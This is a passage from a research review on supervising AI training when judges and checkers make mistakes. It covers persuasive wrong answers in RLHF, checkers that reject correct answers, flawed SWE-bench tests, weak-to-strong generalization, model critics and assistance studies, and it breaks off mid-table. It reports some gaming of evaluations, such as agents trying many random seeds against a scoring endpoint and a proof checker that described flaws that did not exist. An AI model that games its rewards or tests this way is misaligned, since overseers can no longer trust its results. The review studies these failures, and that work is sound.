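They reran the reading experiment with the general reward. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model under training. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and they also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70%. When they took the full story away but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

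Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They argued that real judges with little time can't check a long article either, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They still maintain that nobody trained the models to deceive people, though they accept that what counts as intentional is debatable.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human study. The people in that study had the passage, so their error rates still show how badly people can misgrade a persuasive answer in three minutes. But the critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The programming result is better evidence for that claim, although there too the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat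 surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

In their rerun, training on the general reward made the model much more accurate when the story was included, but taught it almost nothing useful when the story was left out. Both the reward model and the model being trained were given the story, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from a better-informed reward model.

### Judges who prefer convincing answers

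The reading results fit earlier findings about what people like in an answer. Wen and colleagues cite three 2023 studies as evidence that people approve flawed answers that are assertive (Hosking and colleagues), flatter the reader or echo her opinions (Sharma and colleagues), or are long-winded (Kabir and colleagues). Reward models can learn to score the same traits highly. Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a model with a reward learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and its answers became longer and worse.

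A more recent example is the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, which used the original code. Their models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time, but the reward still rose. The reward model couldn't compare the arguments with the story, so the higher scores most likely came from how convincing the arguments sounded.

These are all cases of wrong or poor answers gaining approval. There is less evidence that plainly worded correct answers lose it, but the control experiment by Wen and colleagues hints that they do. The reading model trained on ground truth was rewarded for picking the correct option, regardless of its explanation. It was correct more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing, and many judges chose "unsure". Wen and colleagues count "unsure" as disagreement, so if RLHF used the same rule, a correct answer with a weak explanation would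 earn no reward. Across the two tasks, people's approval of the models trained on ground truth rose only slightly or fell. This evidence is only suggestive, because approval would also be held down if judges caught more wrong answers.

### Automatic checkers that reject correct answers

Confident wording doesn't affect how a program grades an answer. In mathematics, the program typically extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with a reference answer. This can reject a correct answer over a trivial difference in format. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* gives the example of a question about the chance that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. The reference answer is 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but a checker that expected a fraction rejected it.

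*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* also reports how two checkers graded a small model's answers to 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model, which is a more flexible checker, rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, so about half of its verdicts were wrong.

*TinyV* (2025) found false rejections on a larger scale. On one training dataset, 38.5% of the answers that a widely used type of rule-based checker marked wrong were correct. The checker rejected most of these because the answer or the reference answer contained ordinary words. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, whereas a false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that are rejected. For example, if the checker accepted 500 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and rejected the rest,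 about 192 of the rejected answers would also be correct. The false-rejection rate would then be 192 out of 692, or 28%.

How much this harms training depends partly on how easily the model can avoid the rejections. It can learn to write fractions instead of decimals, just as Egashira and colleagues' model learned to drop a formatting symbol. Answers that take a full sentence to state may be harder to adapt. *TinyV* adds a second check to recover correct answers that the rules miss, and reports that this makes training more effective.

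*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) argues that one overall error rate is of little use to a developer, who also needs to know which kinds of correct answer the checker rejects. It proposes a test that needs no human judge. The tester rewrites a reference answer in a way that is certain to preserve its meaning, such as turning a fraction into the equivalent decimal, and submits it to the checker. Any rejection must be an error. Repeating this with different kinds of rewriting shows which ones the checker most often rejects. The method works for short mathematical answers, but it would be much harder to rewrite a page of explanation with the same certainty.

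Automated tests for code also reject correct work, because they may demand more than the task does. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI developers used for a year and a half to compare their models. Three experts had reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a new audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in at least 59.4% of these. According to OpenAI, the tests for these flawed problems reject working solutions.

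In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the problem description didn't specify. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

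The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because o3 kept failing them. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem look hard, so this selection was bound to turn up many bad tests. The roughly 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full 500, and the audit did not cover problems outside this group.

The audit covered a benchmark, not a training run, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from such tests, but it does show one way a model can pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Using such tests as a reward would favour a model that remembered the original fix over one that wrote an equally good fix of its own.

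OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

### Models that outperform their labels

A model trained on flawed labels can be more accurate than those labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) trained large models on labels from much smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models that know more than they do. The large models were almost always more accurate than the small ones.

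The experiment has three steps. The researchers train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and have it label new examples, mistakes included. They train a large model, the strong student, on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered (PGR) shows how far the student got from the supervisor's level towards that ceiling:

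PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The PGR is 0.5 if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 75% and the ceiling is 90%. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with perfect labels scores 1.

Burns and colleagues suggest that this works because the student already has much of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so the labels only need to indicate which task it should do. The student could instead learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes, and the results varied a lot between tasks. On 22 standard language tasks, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it ranged from about zero to above 0.4, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew.

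The third task, predicting which of several ChatGPT responses people had preferred, was the closest to RLHF. The PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Burns and colleagues conclude that human-level supervision, used naively, won't be enough to align models far more capable than people. They trained a reward model but did not train another model against it, so they could not see whether the remaining errors would grow under reinforcement learning.

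Burns and colleagues improved results on the language tasks by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own prediction, even when it disagrees with the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On some datasets the term made little difference or made results worse. The method also depends on the student's own prediction being right, which isn't guaranteed on questions where the student shares the supervisor's mistake.

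These results are encouraging, but they don't cover the hardest case, in which most judges prefer the wrong answer. A weak supervisor that is usually right still gives mostly correct labels, whereas most contractors preferred the rounding answer. Language models may also copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes, because they have learned from so much human writing. In the ChatGPT task, the "correct" labels were themselves human preferences, so the results couldn't show whether a student had avoided the judges' errors.

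*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in April 2026, describes a project at Anthropic in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for better training methods. The task was again to predict which chat response people preferred, with a model of half a billion parameters supervising one of four billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

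That figure probably somewhat overstates how well the methods work, because the agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The researchers caught them exploiting this, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. A better test is whether a method works on other tasks. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods, unchanged, to mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both. The other, which relied on the student's own untrained judgement, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where that judgement was much weaker.

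Anthropic then tried one of the ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own preference data. The idea had scored 0.78, which was not the best score. The method estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each comparison, based partly on the supervisor's confidence and whether the student agrees. It then combines the supervisor's label with the student's preference and trains the student on the corrected label. In principle this could catch systematic errors. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

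Wen, Qiu and colleagues blame the student model's own preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences badly, because they had the model choose between A and B immediately, without reasoning first.

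## Model-written critiques

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to correct mistaken labels after judges had given them. A critic instead tells the judge what is wrong with an answer before she gives her verdict. This should help if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. For example, a programmer can read a page of code for an hour without noticing a bug, then confirm it within a minute once somebody points to the line.

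In the sensor example, a critic that pointed out the flaw in the rounding answer would give the contractor one specific claim to check, and five minutes may be enough for that. But a critic can also raise a false objection, which reports a flaw that doesn't exist. If the contractor believes a false objection to the carry answer, the critic has caused a false rejection.

### Learning to write critiques by imitation

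Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries that each answered a question about one aspect of a text. In one example, the narrator of a story describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and finally thanks him as "Minecraft Steve". The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

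A single model learned several tasks. In the answer task, it wrote a summary. In the critique task, it received a question and a summary and described one flaw. In the helpfulness task, it also received a critique and predicted whether a person would find it valid and helpful. The model also learned to predict whether a summary had any flaw at all and to rewrite a summary in response to a critique.

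The later tasks needed material from the earlier ones, so Saunders and colleagues collected their data in rounds. Contractors first wrote summaries for a model to imitate. They then wrote more than 15,000 critiques of that model's summaries. Finally, they gave about 42,000 verdicts on whether the model's own critiques were helpful. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on all the data they had so far. They used only imitation, without reinforcement learning, so the critic was unlikely to raise an objection that no contractor would have thought of.

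When asked for a critique, the model always wrote one, even if the summary was perfect, which could count against correct answers. It could have reduced this risk by writing nothing when it predicted that a flaw was unlikely, or by discarding critiques it predicted would be unhelpful. In the main experiment with people, however, the helpfulness score only determined the order in which the critiques appeared.

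### What people did with eight critiques

In that experiment, contractors received a question and a summary of a long passage, and had to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. Half of them also saw eight critiques from the model (fewer if some were duplicates). Each critique appeared beside its predicted helpfulness score, with the highest-scoring one first. The contractors could adopt a critique with one click and edit it.

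Some of the summaries came from the model, some from people trying to write a good one, and some from people who deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to notice. The planted flaws gave the researchers some ground truth, because the writer of each misleading summary knew its flaw and could check whether others had found it.

| | Without help | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
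| Critiques judged valid by the summary's author | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per misleading summary (inferred) | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Model's summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The critiques helped contractors find more of the planted flaws with little extra time. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which suggests that contractors didn't simply accept whatever the model wrote. But they listed more flaws in total, so the number of invalid critiques also rose. The inferred row is the number of valid critiques divided by the share that were valid, minus the number of valid critiques. By this estimate, invalid critiques rose by about 70%, compared with 55% for valid ones.

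An invalid critique can unfairly lower the rating of a sound summary, and the experiment did not measure how often this happened. The harm is limited when the summary is misleading, because it deserves a low rating anyway. The average rating of the model's summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Some of that fall was probably deserved, but there was no independent verdict on which summaries were sound. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. They also found that some of the flaws people listed with help were minor or nit-picking. The instructions may have encouraged this, since the contractors' task was to list every flaw they could rather than to decide whether the summary was good enough.

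Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task closer to RLHF, in which contractors compared answers. They tested whether critiques brought one contractor's choices closer to those of five unaided contractors. Critiques written by people helped significantly, while those written by the model helped only slightly, and that improvement could have been noise. The researchers dropped the experiment because detecting an effect would have required much more labelling. Agreement with the unaided contractors was also a weak measure of accuracy, because all five could share a systematic error, and a critique that corrected it would have made the assisted contractor appear less accurate.

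The summaries were also fairly easy to judge without help. OpenAI notes in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that people needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and calls for tests on much harder tasks.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained this model from the GPT-4 family with RLHF. Its critiques quote parts of a program and describe what is wrong with each.

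Critiques are themselves hard to judge, because a contractor may not know whether an obscure complaint is correct or whether a critique has missed something worse. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug in writing, as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. They also tried to ensure that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

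The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered program. She rated whether each one mentioned her bug, whether it missed anything serious, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems. She also gave each critique an overall rating, which supplied the preferences for RLHF. Knowing about the bug made the ratings more consistent. On ordinary code with no known bug, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

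A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but it is also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues used a search procedure to control this trade-off. After each comment, the procedure forces the critic to quote another part of the program, even if it would otherwise have stopped. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats this for four rounds. This produces 28 candidate critiques, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

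reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer, more thorough critiques, which contain more invented bugs. The researchers don't know which bonus size would be best for RLHF. To find out, they would have to collect data and train a model separately for each size, which they considered too expensive.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on programs with naturally occurring bugs, and over 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than people did. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute CriticGPT's advantage mainly to its longer reviews, and partly to contractors not knowing the software libraries involved.

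CriticGPT still invented problems and nitpicked much more often than people did. Human-critic teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, did both less often. Contractors deleted many comments but seldom added any. The teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's, but still contained more invented problems than those of people working alone. The contractors evidently recognised some of the false objections but not all of them.

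Every program in these two test sets contained a known bug, so an invented problem could make a critique worse without making the final verdict wrong, as with the misleading summaries. The results measure how often critics find real bugs, but not how often they would lead a judge to reject correct code.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated as flawless. Whenever the critic reported a problem, another person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers that poorly, so the critic probably found real problems that the first contractor had missed. But in the other 76%, the reviewer either rejected the objection or didn't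 think it mattered much. Some of the 24% may also be false objections that the reviewer believed, since there was no ground truth to check them against.

The paper's appendix describes an experiment that did have ground truth. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one of which passed all the tests, together with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because they sampled many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution.

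In both experiments where people chose between answers, as they do in RLHF, model-written critiques brought no clear improvement. One experiment used a 2022 model and the other an early version of CriticGPT without the search procedure, so a current critic might do better. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs will lead to better training, but they note that a critic could remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. If many contractors read critiques from the same model, a false objection that appears every time could become a systematic error.

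### Rewarding critiques that lead to a better answer

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic without human ratings of its critiques. The critic reads a program and writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of correct or incorrect. A second model, which stays fixed, revises the program in response. The critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests, and 0 otherwise.

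Before this reinforcement learning stage, Xie and colleagues trained the critic to imitate example critiques. The model that wrote the examples could see the test results, but the critic was trained without them. When a program had passed its tests, the model received a hint to give brief, positive feedback, so the critic could learn that some programs need no correction.

The table shows the effect of one round of criticism and revision on programs written for CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. The critic and the model writing the programs both started from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model. Figures are percentages of all programs.

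| Source of the critique | Passing after revision | Wrong programs corrected | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic after imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The figures in the last column look small because only 7.88% of the programs were correct before revision. Of those, the critic trained by imitation led the other model to break 38%. Reinforcement learning reduced this to about 11%.

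The reward depends on the revised program, not on whether the critique was true. If the critic objects falsely to a correct program and the other model ignores the objection or makes a harmless change, the program still passes and the critique earns full reward. A human judge who read the same objection might reject the program. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) partly addresses this problem when selecting critiques to train a stronger model. It keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

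Both methods need tests or known answers for training, so a critic for hard-to-check answers would have to learn on questions that are easier to check, then apply the skill to harder ones. Xie and colleagues found some evidence that this can work. Their critic trained only on code, but on a benchmark that also covers general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, it picked the correct answer from a pair 64.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. However, the benchmark had known answers and involved no human judges. Persuading a judge may also be harder than reaching the right verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic learned to classify answers as correct or incorrect when rewarded directly for it, but improved only slowly when it had to convince a model acting as judge.

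### False objections and the number of correct answers

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that all five models it tested found something to criticise whenever they had to review a claim. One of the researchers checked a sample of 100 reviews of claims with known flaws. All 100 raised a concern, but 56 missed the actual flaw.

A model's critique can sound expert even when it is wrong. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a geometry problem to which one model had correctly answered 17. A second model, acting as reviewer, claimed that the true count must be smaller and cited the nine-point circle, a real theorem about triangles. In response, the first model changed its answer to 7. The example was chosen for its clarity, so it doesn't indicate how common such cases are.

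*ProofCouncil* (2026) used a critic to help a system solve open mathematical problems, and human referees later judged the proofs. On almost all the problems, the critic helped to keep incorrect solutions from being accepted. But on one problem it rejected the solution at every stage, though the referees considered the final proof correct apart from minor revisions, and on another it accepted a proof that the referees rejected. In the debates studied in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to correct ones.

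False objections do more harm when more of the answers are correct. Suppose judges grade 100 answers, of which 80 are correct, and the critic objects to all of them. If the judges uphold 70% of the true objections and 20% of the false ones, they catch 14 of the 20 wrong answers but also penalise 16 of the 80 correct ones. More than half of the answers they penalise are correct, even though they are much more likely to uphold a true objection than a false one.

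Training on these verdicts would still favour correct answers on average, because judges reject 20% of correct answers and accept 30% of wrong ones, which gives a Youden's *J* of 0.5. But false objections may succeed more often against answers that are hard to check. Suppose 10 of the 80 correct answers are hard to check, and judges uphold the false objections to 8 of them and to 8 of the other 70. Judges still reject 16 correct answers in total, but they approve only 20% of the hard-to-check ones. If they approve 30% of wrong answers to the same questions, *J* for those questions is −0.1, and training favours the wrong answers.

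The carry answer could easily be one of these. The contractor already distrusts the strange line in it, so she would probably believe a critic that called the line redundant. The true objection to the rounding answer may be less convincing to her, because it depends on how the chip stores numbers.

Xie and colleagues' results show how the number of initially correct answers affects a critic's usefulness. On a set of basic programming problems, where 78% of first attempts passed, revisions based on GPT-4o's critiques fixed 3.8% of all programs but broke 4.2%, so the pass rate fell slightly. On CodeContests, where few first attempts passed, such revisions fixed 4.9% and broke 2.1%. They broke 26% of the correct programs on CodeContests and only about 5% on the basic problems, but did more harm than good there only because there were so many more correct programs to break.

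False alarms become a bigger problem as the model under training improves. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 model-based evaluators that check the output of an educational AI product, and finds that they produce mostly false alarms once real failures are rare. If one output in 1,000 contains a real failure, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for each real failure.

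### Letting the critic find nothing

A critic that can report "no flaw found" avoids many false objections. Suppose it objects to 90% of wrong answers and 25% of correct ones, and judges approve an answer whenever the critic finds no flaw. As before, judges uphold 70% of true objections and 20% of false ones. The table gives the average results for 100 answers.

| Critic | Correct answers | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers penalised |
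|---|---|---|---|
| Always objects | 80 | 14 | 16 |
| May find no flaw | 80 | 12.6 | 4 |
| Always objects | 95 | 3.5 | 19 |
| May find no flaw | 95 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

With 80 correct answers, judges penalise 12 fewer correct answers when they use the more selective critic instead of the one that always objects, but they let through one or two more wrong ones. With 95 correct answers, they still penalise more correct answers than wrong ones. The calculation also assumes that judges treat the selective critic's objections as they treated those of the critic that always objects. They might trust a critic more if it seldom objects. With 80 correct answers, they would have to uphold 80% of the selective critic's false objections to penalise as many correct answers as they did with the other critic.

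Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to check mathematical proofs. The model lists any problems it finds and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, where 1 means complete and rigorous. At first, its reward depended only on how close this score was to an expert's. This discouraged it from failing correct proofs. But when a proof was flawed, the model could earn full reward by giving the right score, even if the flaws it described didn't exist.

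To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the checker's reports. The meta-verifier rates whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score, and Shao and colleagues multiplied the checker's reward by this rating. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so they may be too high if the checker learned to earn good ratings without writing better reports.

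Shao and colleagues later used the two models to label new proofs without human help. The checker examines each proof many times, and an objection counts only if most of several meta-verifications confirm it. A proof with enough confirmed objections gets a low score, and one with none gets full marks. If the result is unclear, they discard the proof or send it to an expert. A correct proof therefore isn't penalised for an unconfirmed objection, but a wrong proof can pass if every check misses a subtle flaw.

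A benchmark can test whether a critic avoids reporting errors that don't exist. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a model checks a proof and returns a list of errors, or an empty list if it judges the proof correct. The scoring compares this list with known errors and looks for invented ones. This only works if the list of known errors is complete. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) induced a particular false claim in some answers, and initially counted it as a false alarm when a judge model flagged an answer without that claim. People then reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms. In 22, the judge model had found a different, real error. Two were labelling mistakes, one was unclear, and none was a confirmed false alarm. An experiment that plants one flaw and treats every other objection as false can therefore make a critic look much less accurate than it is.

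OpenAI has since used a related system on its own software. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes a model that reviews every code change proposed inside the company. More than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. According to a summary in ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms even if it missed some bugs, so that developers would keep trusting it. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The remaining comments weren't necessarily wrong, since a developer can ignore a valid but minor point. The reviewer checks code that people may use and does not supply training labels, so these figures can't show how its comments would affect a reward. Trębacz also warns that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much. If they assume that code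 is correct because the reviewer found no problems, they will overlook any bugs it missed.

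## Other kinds of assistance and their effect on human accuracy

Any kind of help, not only code review, carries a risk of over-reliance, which means accepting an assistant's view when it is wrong. Besides writing critiques, an assistant can chat with the judge, find evidence, suggest several possible verdicts, give its own verdict with reasons, or split the task into smaller questions.

These could affect the contractor with the sensor question in very different ways. Suppose the assistant finds documentation explaining that 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number only up to 16,777,216. She can see that this is where the user's total stopped, and that rounding the readings wouldn't change it. Suppose instead that the assistant splits the question into parts. One part is whether the strange line in the carry answer always comes to zero, and the assistant has already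 filled in "yes". She learned the same algebra, so she would probably agree and reject the correct answer.

### Chatting with a model

Chat is perhaps the simplest kind of help, and Bowman and colleagues used it in their 2022 sandwiching trial. The table gives the scores.

| | Exam questions | Story questions (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
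| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

Participants found ways to check what the model told them. On the stories, they asked the model for a quote containing the answer, then searched the passage for that quote. The exam questions had no passage, so participants asked the model for specific facts first, or asked it separately whether each option was true or false. They restarted the conversation between questions to see whether the model's answers were consistent. They came to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

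Unlike judges in real training, these participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could see which strategies worked. They also became too confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help. On 84 of the 100 questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but it was right only 81% of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts to see where the improvement came from. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. People may talk more about harder questions, so long conversations don't necessarily cause mistakes. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement came from participants giving their own answer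 when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

A rough calculation shows that people could have made the whole improvement by accepting the model's answer whenever they didn't know their own. Each exam question had four options. If people knew some answers and guessed the rest, their unaided score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of them. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly, without special prompting. If it was equally accurate on the questions people didn't know, accepting its answers to those would have given them a score of about 76%, close to their actual score of 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found difficult.

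The strategy works as long as people know things that the model doesn't. But when a question is hard to check, the judge repeats the model's view. The story questions are better evidence that people can check a model's claims, because five minutes wasn't long enough to read the story but was long enough to look up a quote. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on those questions.

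They also ran their own chat experiment, with two-option questions too specialised for most people. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, so the participants would have done better to accept all its answers.

### Researching an answer after seeing it

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of the two options was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and estimated again. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to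 help them check its answer.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants scored 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, which is not a significant difference. Neither group did better than someone would have done by accepting every answer without research.

The research even made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Their confidence rose less than it did for correct answers, so they did notice some signs of trouble. Many said they believed the model because they had found nothing to contradict it. That would be reasonable for an expert who knows where a contradiction would appear, but a person new to evidence law may read the relevant rule without noticing that it contradicts the answer.

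GPT-4's research questions were not very good either. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39% of its research questions, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. The research questions also made participants slightly less willing to accept GPT-4's correct answers, without making them more sceptical of its wrong ones.

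Something similar could easily happen with the sensor question. If an assistant told the contractor that the rounding answer was correct, a web search would turn up many pages about floating-point rounding errors. They would all seem to support the assistant, even though they don't show that rounding each reading to two decimals would help.

Everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the results can't show how people would have done without it. Recchia and colleagues also stress that they tested only simple kinds of help and that experts might be less prone to this bias.

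### Evidence with and without a verdict

The fact-checking assistant that Bridgers described at Google DeepMind can be used to test how harmful it is to show people a model's opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used it to check sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot. The assistant splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotes, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common verdict as its final one and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

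The researchers then divided people into ten groups averaging 72 members each. One group worked without the assistant but could search the web. The other nine each saw a different selection of the assistant's output. All ten groups judged sentences from a set of 611 on which the model's confidence was at most 75%. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident (62% or lower). The model's verdict was right on only 60.5% of these, and people were more accurate.

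| What the judges saw | Accuracy when the model's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict alone | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
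| Arguments for two opposing verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the combination of search results and quotes significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%. It helped when the model's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the verdict was right, but misled people when it was wrong, even though the interface warned them that it could be incorrect. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

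The evidence for quotes alone is not very strong, since one of nine kinds of help could easily reach this level of significance (p = 0.023) by chance. But the effect has a plausible explanation. Jain and colleagues point out that the model may find a useful source and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. People who see only the source can draw the right one.

The benefit disappeared with practice. By a later round, people from the same pool had raised their average accuracy without help from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Quotes no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than having no help. A laboratory that tests an assistant on new judges may therefore get a result that no longer holds a few months later.

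### Candidate answers and subtasks

Seeing one verdict may encourage a judge to accept it. An assistant could instead offer several verdicts and let the judge choose, or leave the judge the parts of the task that the assistant is unsure about. Shi, Christ and colleagues tested both ideas in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026). They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included checking facts, deciding whether an AI system's message was deceptive, and deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan.

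For the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. The interface showed the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence in each. For the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The judge could edit those answers and had to answer the rest herself. Three people judged each item without help, and three with each kind of help. The most common of the three answers counted as the human verdict.

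Unaided people were right on 62.5% of items. They scored 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. These small differences hide much larger ones, which appear when the items are divided by whether the model was right. Shi and colleagues use two measures for this:

- **Opportunity:** the share of all items on which the people are right and the model is wrong.
- **Risk:** the share of all items on which the people are wrong and the model is right.

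Opportunity is how much people can improve the results by correcting the model, and risk is how much they can worsen them by overruling it. The table's figures for opportunity and risk with help are calculated from the other results.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
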